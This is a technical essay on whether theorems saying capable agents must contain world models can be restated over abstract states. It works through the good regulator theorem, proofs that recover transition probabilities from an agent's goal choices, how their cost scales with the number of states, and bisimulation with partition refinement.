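# State abstraction and bisimulation as a way to make world-model theorems independent of the number of states

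## What the theorems claim and what it means to abstract a state

State abstraction means treating many states of an environment as one. A robot planning a route through a building can treat every position in the kitchen as a single state and lose nothing that matters for the route. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, mostly use state abstraction to make learning more efficient. It may also help with a more theoretical problem. Since 2025, several researchers have proved that any agent that performs well enough at enough goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training. The proofs of these results, called necessity theorems, require a finite list of states and an agent that can return to each of them repeatedly. Many of the agents people care about operate in environments where neither condition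 holds.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) tests its version of the theorem in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. A table of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities completely describes how this environment behaves. For an agent built on a language model that handles customer complaints, the state is the transcript so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible transcripts of 1,000 tokens. A conversation never returns to an earlier state, because its transcript only grows. Read literally, the theorem would imply that this agent contains a table with a row for every transcript. Nobody could check or use such a table, and the proof does not show that the agent contains one, because the proof relies on repeated visits to the same state.

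Papers on language agents, such as *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), cite the theorem. *From Word to World* (2025) treats world modelling in text environments as predicting the next state over many turns of interaction, which is close to what the theorem is about. Applying the theorem there requires deciding what the states are. "The customer wants a refund and has given an order number" is a more promising candidate than a string of 1,000 tokens.

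### The terms

A controlled Markov process consists of states, actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each next state. It has no reward. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent can step left or right along a row of five positions. A step left succeeds with probability p_L and a step right with probability p_R. A failed step leaves the agent where it was, and a successful step off either end moves it to the middle.

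The table of these probabilities is the transition kernel, written P(s′ | s, a). One entry is p_R, the probability that a step right from the middle reaches the next position. In these theorems, "world model" means only an approximation to this table with a known bound on its error.

A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. From the same position, it steps right if the goal is "reach the right end" and left if the goal is "reach the left end". A goal can be a chain of sub-goals, and the goal depth n is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. For example, "reach either end, then be in the middle at the next step" has depth two.

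The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. For the depth-two goal just given, always stepping left succeeds with probability p_L and always stepping right with probability p_R. If p_L is 0.8 and p_R is 0.72, an agent that goes right gets nine tenths of the best possible chance, a shortfall of 0.1. (An agent with a small enough failure rate would have to go left, and so its choice gives away which probability is larger. Richens and colleagues build their recovery of the whole kernel on choices of this sort.)

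A raw state is the full situation, such as an entire transcript. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2022) defines an abstraction map φ as a function that sends each raw state to an abstract state. For the complaints agent, φ might record whether the customer has given an order number and whether the agent has issued a refund, which makes four abstract states. A block is the set of all raw states that φ sends to the same abstract state, such as all transcripts with an order number and no refund.

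Any function can serve as φ, so a block can contain states that behave very differently. Suppose a block contains two transcripts. In one the customer is content, and the question "shall I close the case?" gets a yes with probability 0.9; in the other the customer is furious, and the probability is 0.1. The abstract model needs a single probability for the block. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) takes a weighted average over the raw states, where the weights can be any probability distribution on the block. Equal weights give 0.5, which is wrong for both transcripts. A natural alternative, as *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, is to weight each raw state by how often the agent visits it. But then the block's probability depends partly on the agent's behavior, which is awkward in a table that is supposed to describe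 the environment.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea that success requires a model is much older than 2025. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to show that making a model is necessary rather than optional, and even concluded that the brain must model its environment.

A system's state s follows a fixed distribution p(S). A regulator observes the state perfectly and responds with an action r drawn from a conditional distribution p(R | S). The state and action together determine an outcome z = ψ(r, s). Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy H(Z), a measure of how spread out the outcomes are, is as low as possible. To keep the proof simple, they also assume that all the best regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

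The proof relies on the fact that moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one lowers entropy. Suppose a regulator responds to state s sometimes with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall, so it was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in response to s must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without raising the entropy. Conant and Ashby regard the remaining randomness as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator is a function h from system states to actions, and they call this function a model.

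Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem therefore proves less than its title claims, because it covers only good regulators with no surplus randomness. The larger problem is that h doesn't have to contain much. For example, a hypothetical heating controller faces four equally likely kinds of weather.

| Weather today | Outcome if it heats | Outcome if it cools | Chance that tomorrow is cold |
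|---|---|---|---|
| cold, dry | comfortable | too cold | 0.9 |
| cold, wet | comfortable | too cold | 0.2 |
| hot, dry | too hot | comfortable | 0.2 |
| hot, wet | too hot | comfortable | 0.1 |

*Derivation.* A controller that tosses a coin on cold, dry days and otherwise responds correctly makes the room comfortable with probability 7/8 and too cold with probability 1/8, an entropy of about 0.54 bits. If it always heats on cold, dry days, the entropy falls to zero. "Comfortable" is the only outcome available in all four states, so the only optimal regulator is the one that heats when it is cold and cools when it is hot. It merges the two cold states into one block and the two hot states into another, because the states in each block need the same response. The last column does not affect which regulator is optimal. A cold, dry day and a cold, wet day are in the same block although very different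 weather follows them, so nobody could learn the difference between 0.9 and 0.2 by watching the controller.

The problem gets worse if the controller has a third button, "automatic", that makes the room comfortable in any weather. Pressing it every day gives zero entropy, so a constant function now qualifies as a model of the weather. Each of the four states now has two buttons that work, so 2⁴ = 16 functions qualify, with one to three blocks each. One of these functions groups cold, wet days with hot, wet days but separates cold, dry days from cold, wet ones. "Simplest" in the theorem means free of randomness, and the theorem doesn't require the blocks to be few or sensible.

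Others have made the point about constant regulators without the table. For this reason, Richens and colleagues do not count a deterministic policy as evidence of a model. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, makes the same objection and relays an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem: a thermostat that almost always holds a room at 350°F scores very well on entropy. Virgo and colleagues replace the notion of model with one in which an observer attributes beliefs about the environment to the regulator, and these beliefs must change consistently as sensory input arrives. Their result covers any regulator that can keep the combined system within a set of good states, but it again allows trivial models.

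Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem is still useful for state abstraction, because its function h sorts the system's states into blocks, one for each action in use. Mathematicians call the set of these blocks a quotient. It follows immediately that there are never more blocks than actions, even if the system has a billion states. The theorem is therefore already about a quotient whose size does not depend on the number of raw states, though that quotient need not predict anything.

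### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, repairs the theorem in stages. The milder repair gives the regulator only some evidence X about the system state S, and has it maximise expected utility rather than minimise entropy, as Conant and Ashby did. The simplest optimal regulator then picks the same action for any two inputs that lead to the same posterior, the probabilities for S given the evidence. It behaves as if it computed the posterior and then discarded the evidence. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves the counterpart for entropy, and adds that results of this type concern only the relation between inputs and outputs. They don't determine what happens inside the regulator, and in some set-ups a constant function still satisfies them.

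The main repair adds memory and delay by giving the agent information in two steps. The agent first sees X and reduces it to a summary M, after which it no longer has X. It then receives a second input Y and chooses its action from M and Y. Y determines the "game", Wentworth's term for the decision problem about S that the agent faces. Since the agent writes M before it knows Y, M has to be good enough for every game that might come up.

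Wentworth then requires the agent to play optimally and its summary M to carry as little information as optimal play allows. He also requires a set of games rich enough that, whenever two inputs lead to different posteriors over S, the best strategy differs between them in at least one game. Under these conditions, M takes the same value for two inputs exactly when their posteriors agree, so M is the posterior, up to a change of labels. If the posteriors differ, the best strategies differ in some game, and an agent with the same M for both inputs would play that game suboptimally for at least one of them. If the posteriors agree, the best strategies also agree (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the best strategy is unique), so an M that distinguished the inputs would carry unnecessary information.

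*Derivation.* In the weather table, let X be today's weather and S whether tomorrow is cold, and let each game be a bet that costs q now and pays 1 if tomorrow is cold. The best play is to accept whenever the chance of a cold tomorrow exceeds q. If the only possible bet has q = 0.5, the agent accepts after a cold, dry day and declines after any other, so two blocks suffice. If a bet at q = 0.15 is also possible, the summary must also separate out hot, wet days, which gives three blocks: cold and dry; cold and wet together with hot and dry; hot and wet. Two kinds of day now share a block exactly when they give the same chance of a cold tomorrow. The heating controller grouped cold, wet days with cold, dry ones, whereas here they are grouped with hot, dry days because the tasks are different.

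In practice, no set of games will be rich in Wentworth's full sense, but the same argument still works. The smallest sufficient summary then merges two inputs exactly when every available game has the same best strategy for both (again a derivation). If the chances on two kinds of day had been 0.90 and 0.89, only a bet priced between those values would have forced the agent to distinguish the two kinds of day.

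Requiring a minimal summary only forces the agent to drop distinctions. Without that requirement, M must still keep every distinction that the games can test, though it may keep others too. A necessity theorem only has to show that the agent keeps the testable distinctions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows this without assuming perfect play. If an agent's average shortfall on a family of bets is low, its memory must separate situations that the bets distinguish by a wide enough margin. Nayebi adds that no theorem could show that an agent must keep a distinction that none of its goals ever tests.

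With a single fixed utility, a regulator may need to model very little of the environment. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a reply to Wentworth's post, argues that modelling the utility is then enough, and that a model of the environment "does not seem so important". Wentworth agreed entirely about the 1970 theorem and to some extent about the repaired one. This seems right, and it means that the result depends entirely on the variety of the games.

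Even with all that variety, a summary that keeps the right distinctions is not yet a transition kernel. Wentworth's M records what the evidence reveals about a state, and need not record what each action would do next. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) find the same limitation in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, where an agent works in one of several environments without being told which. If two environments require incompatible actions at the same state, and every near-optimal policy is likely enough to pass through that state, then the agent's memory must differ between the two. If some action is good enough in both, the memory need not differ, just as with the "automatic" button. Yamin and colleagues say that this separation does not identify the transition kernel. To recover it approximately, they add probe goals, whose values match predictions about the next state, and assume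 that the memory is good enough to estimate those values.

### Dynamics over blocks

The model in Conant and Ashby's result has few blocks but makes no predictions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues recovers a model that does predict, but its table grows with the square of the number of states. For an abstraction map with K blocks, one would like to show that an agent competent at goals about blocks must determine the probability of each next block, given the current block and the action, up to an error that depends on K and not on the number of raw states. For the complaints agent, with four blocks and, say, five actions, these probabilities form a table of 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 numbers.

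The existing extensions leave this open. Nayebi's theorem for fully observed environments still assumes a finite set of states, as does Cifuentes's work, which extends model recovery to agents that randomise and to partially observed environments. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) does cover continuous state spaces, where the number of goals usually matters less than how well they cover the space. This suggests that the number of states may not be the real obstacle. But the method recovers the model from the agent's Q-values, which are estimates of the long-run reward from each action, and a Q-value can reveal much more than a choice of action.

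The 80 numbers are well defined without any choice of weights if φ groups the raw states into blocks that form a bisimulation. This means that raw states in the same block share the properties that goals may mention and have the same probabilities of moving to each block. A bisimulation can still be useless. If goals may mention no property of the states, φ can put every transcript in a single block. The abstract kernel then has one entry for each action, and every entry equals 1, so the "model" is exactly right for any agent in any environment. A restated theorem therefore needs both an error bound that doesn't depend on the number of raw states and blocks between which the probabilities could have been different.

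## How a world model is read from an agent's choices, and where the number of states enters

The error bound in the theorem of Richens and colleagues does not include the number of states. The result still depends on that number through the goals the agent must be good at and through the way errors on single transitions add up. The proof shows where this happens.

### The theorem and its assumptions

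The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities do not change over time, and it is "communicating", meaning that any state can be reached from any other by some sequence of actions. The agent sees the current state, and its policy is deterministic.

Each sub-goal is a set of states, or of state-action pairs, that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually, and a goal may join several chains of sub-goals by "or". The agent must have a failure rate of at most δ on every goal of depth up to n, for some n greater than 1. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P = P(s′ | s, a), with

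|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.075 when the agent has δ = 0.1 and n = 101. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success probability (δ = 0.9) has the same bound at n = 901, so greater depth can make up for poor performance. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as a term of order δ/√n plus one of order 1/n.

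### Reading one probability

In the row of five positions, somebody who wants to learn p_R, the probability that a step right from the middle succeeds, can give the agent a diagnostic goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can first step right and then have at most k successes in its next ten tries at stepping right from the middle, or it can first step left and then have more than k successes in those ten tries. The first step only signals which option the agent is pursuing. The agent may take as long as it likes to get back to the middle between tries.

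If p_R is 0.72, the chances are as follows.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.118 | 0.882 | left |
| 6 | 0.298 | 0.702 | left |
| 7 | 0.562 | 0.438 | right |
| 8 | 0.817 | 0.183 | right |

*Derivation.* A perfect agent switches from left to right at k = 7, which gives 7/10 as the estimate of p_R. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same place. Stepping left at k = 7 would give it a 0.438 chance of success instead of 0.562, a shortfall of 22%, and stepping right at k = 6 would give a larger shortfall. The theorem guarantees only an error below 0.15 here, so the bound can be quite loose.

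In general, the agent takes action a in state s N times, and X counts how often the next state is s′. Richens and colleagues first show that the best chance of achieving either half of the goal is the corresponding binomial probability, P(X ≤ k) or P(X > k). Their proof adds an imaginary action that returns the agent to s with certainty. An extra option can't lower the best chance, and with this one available, nothing the agent does between tries can affect the count. The agent can do equally well in the real environment, because with finitely many communicating states it can keep trying routes back to s until one works. Cifuentes, who extends the theorem to partially observed environments, shows that the agent has the same chances even if it wanders at random between tries.

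The next step deals with imperfect agents. If the agent chooses the "at most k" half, then P(X ≤ k) must be at least (1 − δ) times P(X > k), since otherwise its failure rate would exceed δ. The reverse holds if it chooses "more than k". Let k* be the smallest k at which the agent chooses "at most k". Comparing its choices at k* and at k* − 1 gives two inequalities:

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

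For a perfect agent the right-hand sides are 1/2, which makes k* a median of X. For δ = 0.1 they are 0.474, so k* can be slightly off the median. Either way k* cannot lie far out in a tail of the distribution. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality says that X lands t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and likewise below. Setting this against (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) gives t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ), and therefore

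|k* − NP| ≤ √( NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ) ).

Dividing by N bounds the error of the estimate k*/N. Each try uses two sub-goals, one for taking a in s and one for where the agent lands, and the opening step uses one more. N tries therefore have depth n = 2N + 1, and substituting this gives the theorem. (For the faster rate at small δ, the estimate is (k* − ½)/N and a normal approximation replaces Chebyshev's inequality.)

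This depends very little on what a state is. The agent must be able to return to s, the chance of landing in s′ must be the same on every try, and someone must be able to tell s′ from every other state. If the states are transcripts, the first condition fails because the agent can't return to an earlier one.

### Why immediate goals are not enough

Suppose a myopic agent is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step", but not for longer goals. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy puts no bound on any single transition probability. For each goal, the agent only needs to know which action has the highest chance of success. If all actions in an environment have the same effect, every choice is optimal. Any myopic policy therefore fits this environment, and the probability of reaching s′, which is the same for every action, could be anything between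 0 and 1.

If such an agent steps left, we learn that p_L is at least as large as p_R, but both could be near 1 or near 0. The diagnostic goal avoids this ambiguity by comparing an event with its own complement, counted over several tries, with a threshold k set by the person asking. The agent's choice then depends on how one unknown probability compares with a known number, rather than with another unknown probability.

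Longer horizons alone do not solve the problem either. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much one learns about an environment from being told the optimal policy for a single reward summed over time. If all transition tables are equally likely beforehand, the answer is |S| log₂|A| bits for any reward that is not the same in every state. There are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, and each is uniquely optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions in a state also swaps which of them is best. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, for an environment with 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters.

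Harwood and colleagues chose rewards partly because they find the diagnostic goals "unnatural". The complaint is fair, since few people would train an agent to count its own successes at stepping right. But one natural goal determines only a small share of the table, and a smaller share in larger environments, because the bits per free number fall roughly as 1/|S|.

### Where the number of states enters

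The proof requires competence at far fewer goals than all those of depth n. Richens and colleagues say that about n simple goals are enough, but that covers only a single transition. Nayebi notes that the number of diagnostic goals for the whole table grows as n|A||S|². With 20 states, 5 actions and 50 tries, there are 2,000 transitions with 51 thresholds each, or 102,000 goals. A binary search for the switching point cuts this to six questions per transition. It doesn't cut the required competence in the same way, because nobody knows in advance which six questions will be needed. For the agent that handles complaints, there are about 10⁹³⁹⁸ pairs of transcripts.

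*Derivation.* No choice of goals would remove this growth. Each answer is a choice between two first actions, so it gives at most one bit. Specifying every row of the table to within a small fixed total error takes at least a fixed fraction of a bit for each of the |A||S|² entries, so the number of answers must grow at least in proportion to |A||S|².

The theorem's stated assumption is far more demanding than this, because it covers every goal of depth n. Cifuentes finds that the number of these goals is doubly exponential in n|S||A|, roughly 2 to the power 2^(n|S||A|). In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are more than 10⁶⁰ chains of depth two, and any collection of them joined by "or" is a goal. Even a single diagnostic goal is enormous when written out as chains. "At most k or more than k successes in 50 tries" is one line of English, but it covers every possible order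 of successes and failures, which makes 2⁵⁰ chains. Whether this matters depends on how the agent is given its goals, since an agent that understands English can be given the one-line version.

Size also affects what the bound means. It is a bound on the absolute error, and *(derivation)* it exceeds P itself whenever

P < 2 / (2 + (n − 1)(1 − δ)).

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, an estimate of zero satisfies the theorem for any transition with probability below about 0.022. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn rare transitions. This is reasonable if those transitions matter little, but in a large environment every transition can be rare.

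*Derivation.* Suppose an action leads to 100 next states with equal probability, and a perfect agent is tested with 50 tries for each next state. The chance that a given next state never comes up in 50 tries is 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61. "At most k" is therefore the better choice at every threshold, including k = 0, so every estimate is zero and the recovered row of the table is 100 zeros. Each entry is wrong by only 0.01, which is within the theorem's error bound, but the row contains no information about where the agent will end up. An agent that always chose "at most k" would also have passed every one of these tests with a failure rate of zero.

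To judge a whole row, one can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute errors over next states. For two probability distributions it is also the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. *(Derivation.)* Adding up the theorem's bounds gives the largest total when all next states are equally likely, and then the distance is at most

½ √( 2(|S| − 1) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

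To bring this down to 0.05 with δ = 0.1, the depth n has to be about 222 times |S|, or about 4,200 for 20 states. The bound is zero for impossible transitions, so only the possible next states count. This reduces the required depth a lot in a maze but not much in text, where the depth is about 11 million if the next state can differ by any one of 50,000 tokens. The example with 100 zeros shows that the number of tries has to grow with the number of outcomes if one asks about them one at a time, so the large depth isn't just due to slack in Chebyshev's inequality.

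### Average competence, and an agent that knows nothing

No real agent is reliable on every goal, and many real agents randomise. Nayebi allows for both by bounding only δ̄, the failure rate averaged with equal weight over all diagnostic goals, that is, over all s, a, s′ and k. A wrong choice raises the failure rate a lot only when one half of the goal is clearly better. If the better half has chance ½ + m, and the agent picks the other half with probability w, its failure rate is at least w × 4m/(1 + 2m). If the failure rate is low, w must therefore be small wherever m is large. The thresholds where m is small lie within a few standard deviations of NP, so there are few of them relative to N.

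The estimate replaces the single switching point by a sum. One adds up the probabilities with which the agent picks "more than k", over all thresholds k, subtracts ½ and divides by N. The average error over all entries of the table is then at most

t/√N + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N,

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), and γ is any number between 0 and ½ that marks where "clearly better" begins.

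As Nayebi remarks, the formula for this bound does not depend on the size of the goal family, but the average on the left-hand side hides a dependence on that size.

*Derivation.* Each row of the table has |S| probabilities that add up to 1, so the average entry is 1/|S|. Guessing zero for every entry therefore gives an average error of exactly 1/|S|. This is 0.05 with 20 states, 0.001 with 1,000 states, and practically zero with the transcripts. Since c is always less than 1, the bound is larger than δ̄, so it can improve on the guess of zero only if δ̄ is below 1/|S|.

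One might hope that agents with a low δ̄ nevertheless know something, and that only the bound is weak. This isn't so either.

*Derivation.* Consider an agent that always picks "at most k" and then acts at random. Once it has chosen a half of the goal, no agent has a better chance of achieving that half. It chooses the wrong half only when the threshold k is below the median of X. By Markov's inequality, the median is either zero or less than 2NP, so for each transition the agent is wrong at less than a fraction 2P of the thresholds. Averaged over the transition table, its failure rate is below 2/|S|. In an environment with 1,000 states, this agent has an average failure rate under 0.002 on the full set of diagnostic goals, even though its policy is the same in every environment.

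This is the same problem as the constant regulator, in a theorem designed to exclude it. Nayebi is aware of the problem and, in the part of the paper on partially observed environments, requires each of the two bets to be clearly right reasonably often. The theorem for fully observed environments has no such condition. Adding up the errors in each row before averaging over rows is a simple remedy. Guessing zero then has an error of 1 however many states there are, and the bound, now multiplied by |S|, rules out that guess only when it is below 1.

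### Simpler goals

Cifuentes keeps a failure rate that must hold for every goal, but lets the agent randomise. With L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error after N tries is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L/N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

This requires δ to be below ½. An agent that chooses its half of the goal by coin toss always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

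A second result by Cifuentes replaces the enormous disjunctions with goals of width two, which join only two chains. The agent chooses between r successes in a row and q failures in a row, which it can achieve with probability at most P^r and (1 − P)^q respectively. With q fixed at N, the value of r at which the agent's preference changes gives the ratio log(1 − P)/log P to within about 1/N, and P can be calculated from this ratio. For a deterministic agent, the error in P is of order (log N)/N, provided again that δ is below ½.

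This improves on the 1/√N of the general bound, but only for imperfect agents. A perfect agent's switching point in the original goals is a median of X, which is within 1 of NP, so the error is already at most about 1/N. Imperfection affects the new goals less because each extra success in the chain multiplies the chance by P, so slack of a factor 1 − δ can move the switching point by only a few repetitions, however long the chains are.

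However, the agent almost never achieves these goals. *(Derivation.)* With P = 0.3, the chance of 50 failures in a row is about 2 in 100 million, so nobody could tell by observation whether an agent comes within 10% of the best possible chance. In the original goals, the better half always has a chance of at least ½, so one could measure an agent's failure rate by running it. The width-two goals suit an environment whose probabilities the tester already knows, or an agent whose competence somebody can prove.

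They also do not remove the dependence on the number of states. Each transition now requires only a few short goals, but there are still |A||S|² transitions, and the number of width-two goals is still exponential in n|S||A|.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm that already uses goals of this shape. In their random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, each action in each state has at most five possible outcomes. Their agent learns a model from a random walk through the environment and plans with it. They varied the length of the walk from 500 to 10,000 steps and trained ten agents at each length. The algorithm saw only the agents' choices. The mean errors include these:

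| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Guessing zero for all 2,000 entries would give a mean error of 0.05. The results look poor by comparison, because agents trained on 2,000 steps never beat that error and the best agents improve on it by less than half.

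However, this is probably the wrong comparison. *(Derivation.)* If 0.155 were an average over all 2,000 entries, the errors in a row of 20 would add up to 3.1. Two rows of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total, so an algorithm that reads the agent's own model at all accurately could not produce this figure. The numbers make sense if the average covers only outcomes that can happen, of which there are at most 500. An agent that has taken 10,000 steps has tried each state-action pair about 100 times. With five equally likely outcomes, sampling noise alone would put its estimates off by about 0.03, almost exactly the error in the table. Guessing zero on these entries gives a mean error of at least 0.2, and every result in the table is better than that.

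So the algorithm works, and at large depths nearly all the remaining error comes from the agent's own imperfect knowledge of the environment. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's worst-case bound guarantees nothing here, but the agents' failure rates were low on average. The experiment is weaker evidence that competent agents must contain models, since these agents had one built in. It also provides no evidence about larger environments, because the number of states was always 20.

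### Asking about fewer things

Several later results reduce what one has to recover. If one can read an agent's Q-values as well as its choices, each goal supplies a linear equation in the unknown probabilities of the next states. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* therefore requires at least as many goals as states for its guarantee in finite, random environments. That minimum is much smaller than n|A||S|², but it still grows with the number of states. If the environment is deterministic, a single typical goal is enough. In three versions of a small maze, one goal sufficed for nearly perfect recovery when moves were deterministic, four when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

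Another option is to do without the full table. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents able to carry out basic instructions, such as picking up a block, must have a partial model, which covers only the situations in which such an action can achieve what the agent intends. In simulated tabletop tasks, planning with a partial model earned higher rewards than planning with a full one. A partial model leaves rows out of the table, but each remaining row still describes particular states.

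Columns are easier to remove, because the proof doesn't require the outcome of a try to be a single state. Sub-goals may be sets of states, so one can ask whether the agent lands in a set g at most k times or more than k times. The same argument then bounds the error in the probability of g.

*Derivation.* Since P(1 − P) is at most ¼, this error is at most √(1/(2(n − 1)(1 − δ))) for every set g. Someone who asked about every set could then pick any distribution that agrees with all the answers to within this error, and its total variation distance from the true distribution would be at most twice the error. With δ = 0.1, a depth of about 890 guarantees a distance of at most 0.05, whatever the number of states. The number of questions still grows with the number of states, because |S| states have 2^|S| subsets, which is about a million when |S| is 20.

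If only four groups of next states matter, such as the four abstract states of the complaints agent, one can ask about those four instead of all the subsets. The earlier calculation, with 4 in place of |S|, then gives a depth of about 670. However, the agent still starts from a single raw state and has to return to it for every try.

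## Choosing which differences between states to ignore

The agent would not have to return to the same raw state if other raw states could stand in for it. For example, a support agent that works through a queue of technical tickets never sees the same raw state twice, because its raw state is the whole transcript, including earlier tickets. Let φ map each transcript to one of four abstract states according to the current ticket's status: new, diagnosed, resolved or escalated to a human. A new ticket follows each closed one, so the agent can return to any of the four abstract states repeatedly.

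A transcript contains everything that has happened so far, so the probabilities of what comes next depend only on it. But there are infinitely many such histories. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent meets only finitely many histories while it learns. It can therefore be near-optimal after every possible history only if it reduces them to finitely many abstract states. In their example, the agent plays the children's game of hot and cold on an infinite grid and hears only whether its last step took it closer to the goal. Eight abstract states, one for each direction of movement, are enough to find the goal in near-optimal time.

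However, a small number of recurring states is easy to produce. Sorting the transcripts into four groups by the length of the last message would give states that recur just as reliably.

### Lumpability and bisimulation

The abstract states also need their own transition probabilities. The condition for this comes from the theory of Markov chains, which have states and transition probabilities but no actions. In their textbook, Kemeny and Snell call a chain lumpable for a given grouping of states into blocks if the sequence of blocks is also a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities wherever the original chain starts. Tian and Kannan (2006), in *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes*, quote Kemeny and Snell's criterion that, for any two blocks, all states in the first must have the same total probability of moving into the second. Equivalently, averaging these probabilities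 over the states in a block must leave them unchanged, however the states are weighted.

*Derivation.* Suppose that 30% of customers write in French, and that a diagnostic question reveals the cause of a problem with probability 0.6 in English but only 0.3 in French. On a fresh ticket, the first question succeeds with probability 0.51. If it fails, the customer is more likely to be one who writes in French, so the second question succeeds with probability 0.47. If that fails too, the third succeeds with probability 0.43. The abstract state is "new" and the action is the same each time, so a table with one success probability for that state and action cannot be right for all three questions.

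Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, describe the same effect in a grid world, where the chance of getting from one region to another depends on where the agent entered the first region. They fix this by letting the abstract probabilities depend on the previous block as well as the current one. This wouldn't help with the French speakers, because the previous block is "new" for both the second question and the third.

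Bisimulation applies Kemeny and Snell's criterion to each action separately. Larsen and Skou introduced it for probabilistic processes, and *Disjunctive Probabilistic Modal Logic is Enough for Bisimilarity on Reactive Probabilistic Systems* (Bernardo and Miculan, 2016) notes that it coincides with lumpability for Markov chains. In 2003, Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to Markov decision processes, which have rewards as well as actions. Their definition allows two states to share a block only if, for every action, both give the same reward and have the same probability of moving to each block. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives an example in which one can merge all observations where the dirty dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, whatever the wallpaper looks like. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas,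 2026) describes states that are bisimilar in this sense as perfectly equivalent for planning.

A controlled Markov process has no rewards, so here labels, the properties that goals may mention, take their place.

### Finding the blocks

A toy version of the support agent has six raw states and two actions, asking a diagnostic question and trying a fix. Customers still write in English or French, but the language no longer affects how well either action works. Goals may mention the labels "open" (for both new and diagnosed tickets), "resolved" and "escalated".

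| State | After "ask" | After "fix" |
|---|---|---|
| new, English | diagnosed, English 0.6; no change 0.4 | resolved 0.1; escalated 0.3; no change 0.6 |
| new, French | diagnosed, French 0.6; no change 0.4 | resolved 0.1; escalated 0.3; no change 0.6 |
| diagnosed, English | no change 0.9; escalated 0.1 | resolved 0.8; escalated 0.2 |
| diagnosed, French | no change 0.9; escalated 0.1 | resolved 0.8; escalated 0.2 |
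| resolved | new, English 0.7; new, French 0.3 | new, English 0.7; new, French 0.3 |
| escalated | new, English 0.7; new, French 0.3 | new, English 0.7; new, French 0.3 |

The standard way to find a bisimulation is partition refinement. It starts by grouping states with the same label into blocks, then splits any block whose states have different probabilities of moving to some block. It repeats this with the new blocks until none of them split.

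*Derivation.* The labels give three blocks, and the "open" block contains four states. A fix moves a ticket from "open" to "resolved" with probability 0.1 if the ticket is new and 0.8 if somebody has diagnosed it, so the block splits into new and diagnosed tickets. In the second round, a question moves both new states to the diagnosed block with probability 0.6, and the two diagnosed states also have the same transition probabilities to each block. No block splits, so the four blocks are the abstract states. Deleting the languages from the table gives their kernel.

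After a question, the two new states never move to the same diagnosed state, since one leads only to English tickets and the other only to French ones. Bisimulation allows this because it requires only that the two states have the same total probability of moving into each block.

The procedure separates two states only when every valid grouping would have to separate them, so the result has the fewest blocks that the labels permit. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that does this from any starting partition. The algorithm is designed for environments described by a set of variables, so that it never has to list all the states. Model checking, in which software verifies that a system has certain properties, still uses the method. *Using Splitter Ordering Heuristics to Improve Bisimulation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Mohagheghi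 and Salehi, 2025) proposes ways to speed up the repeated splitting.

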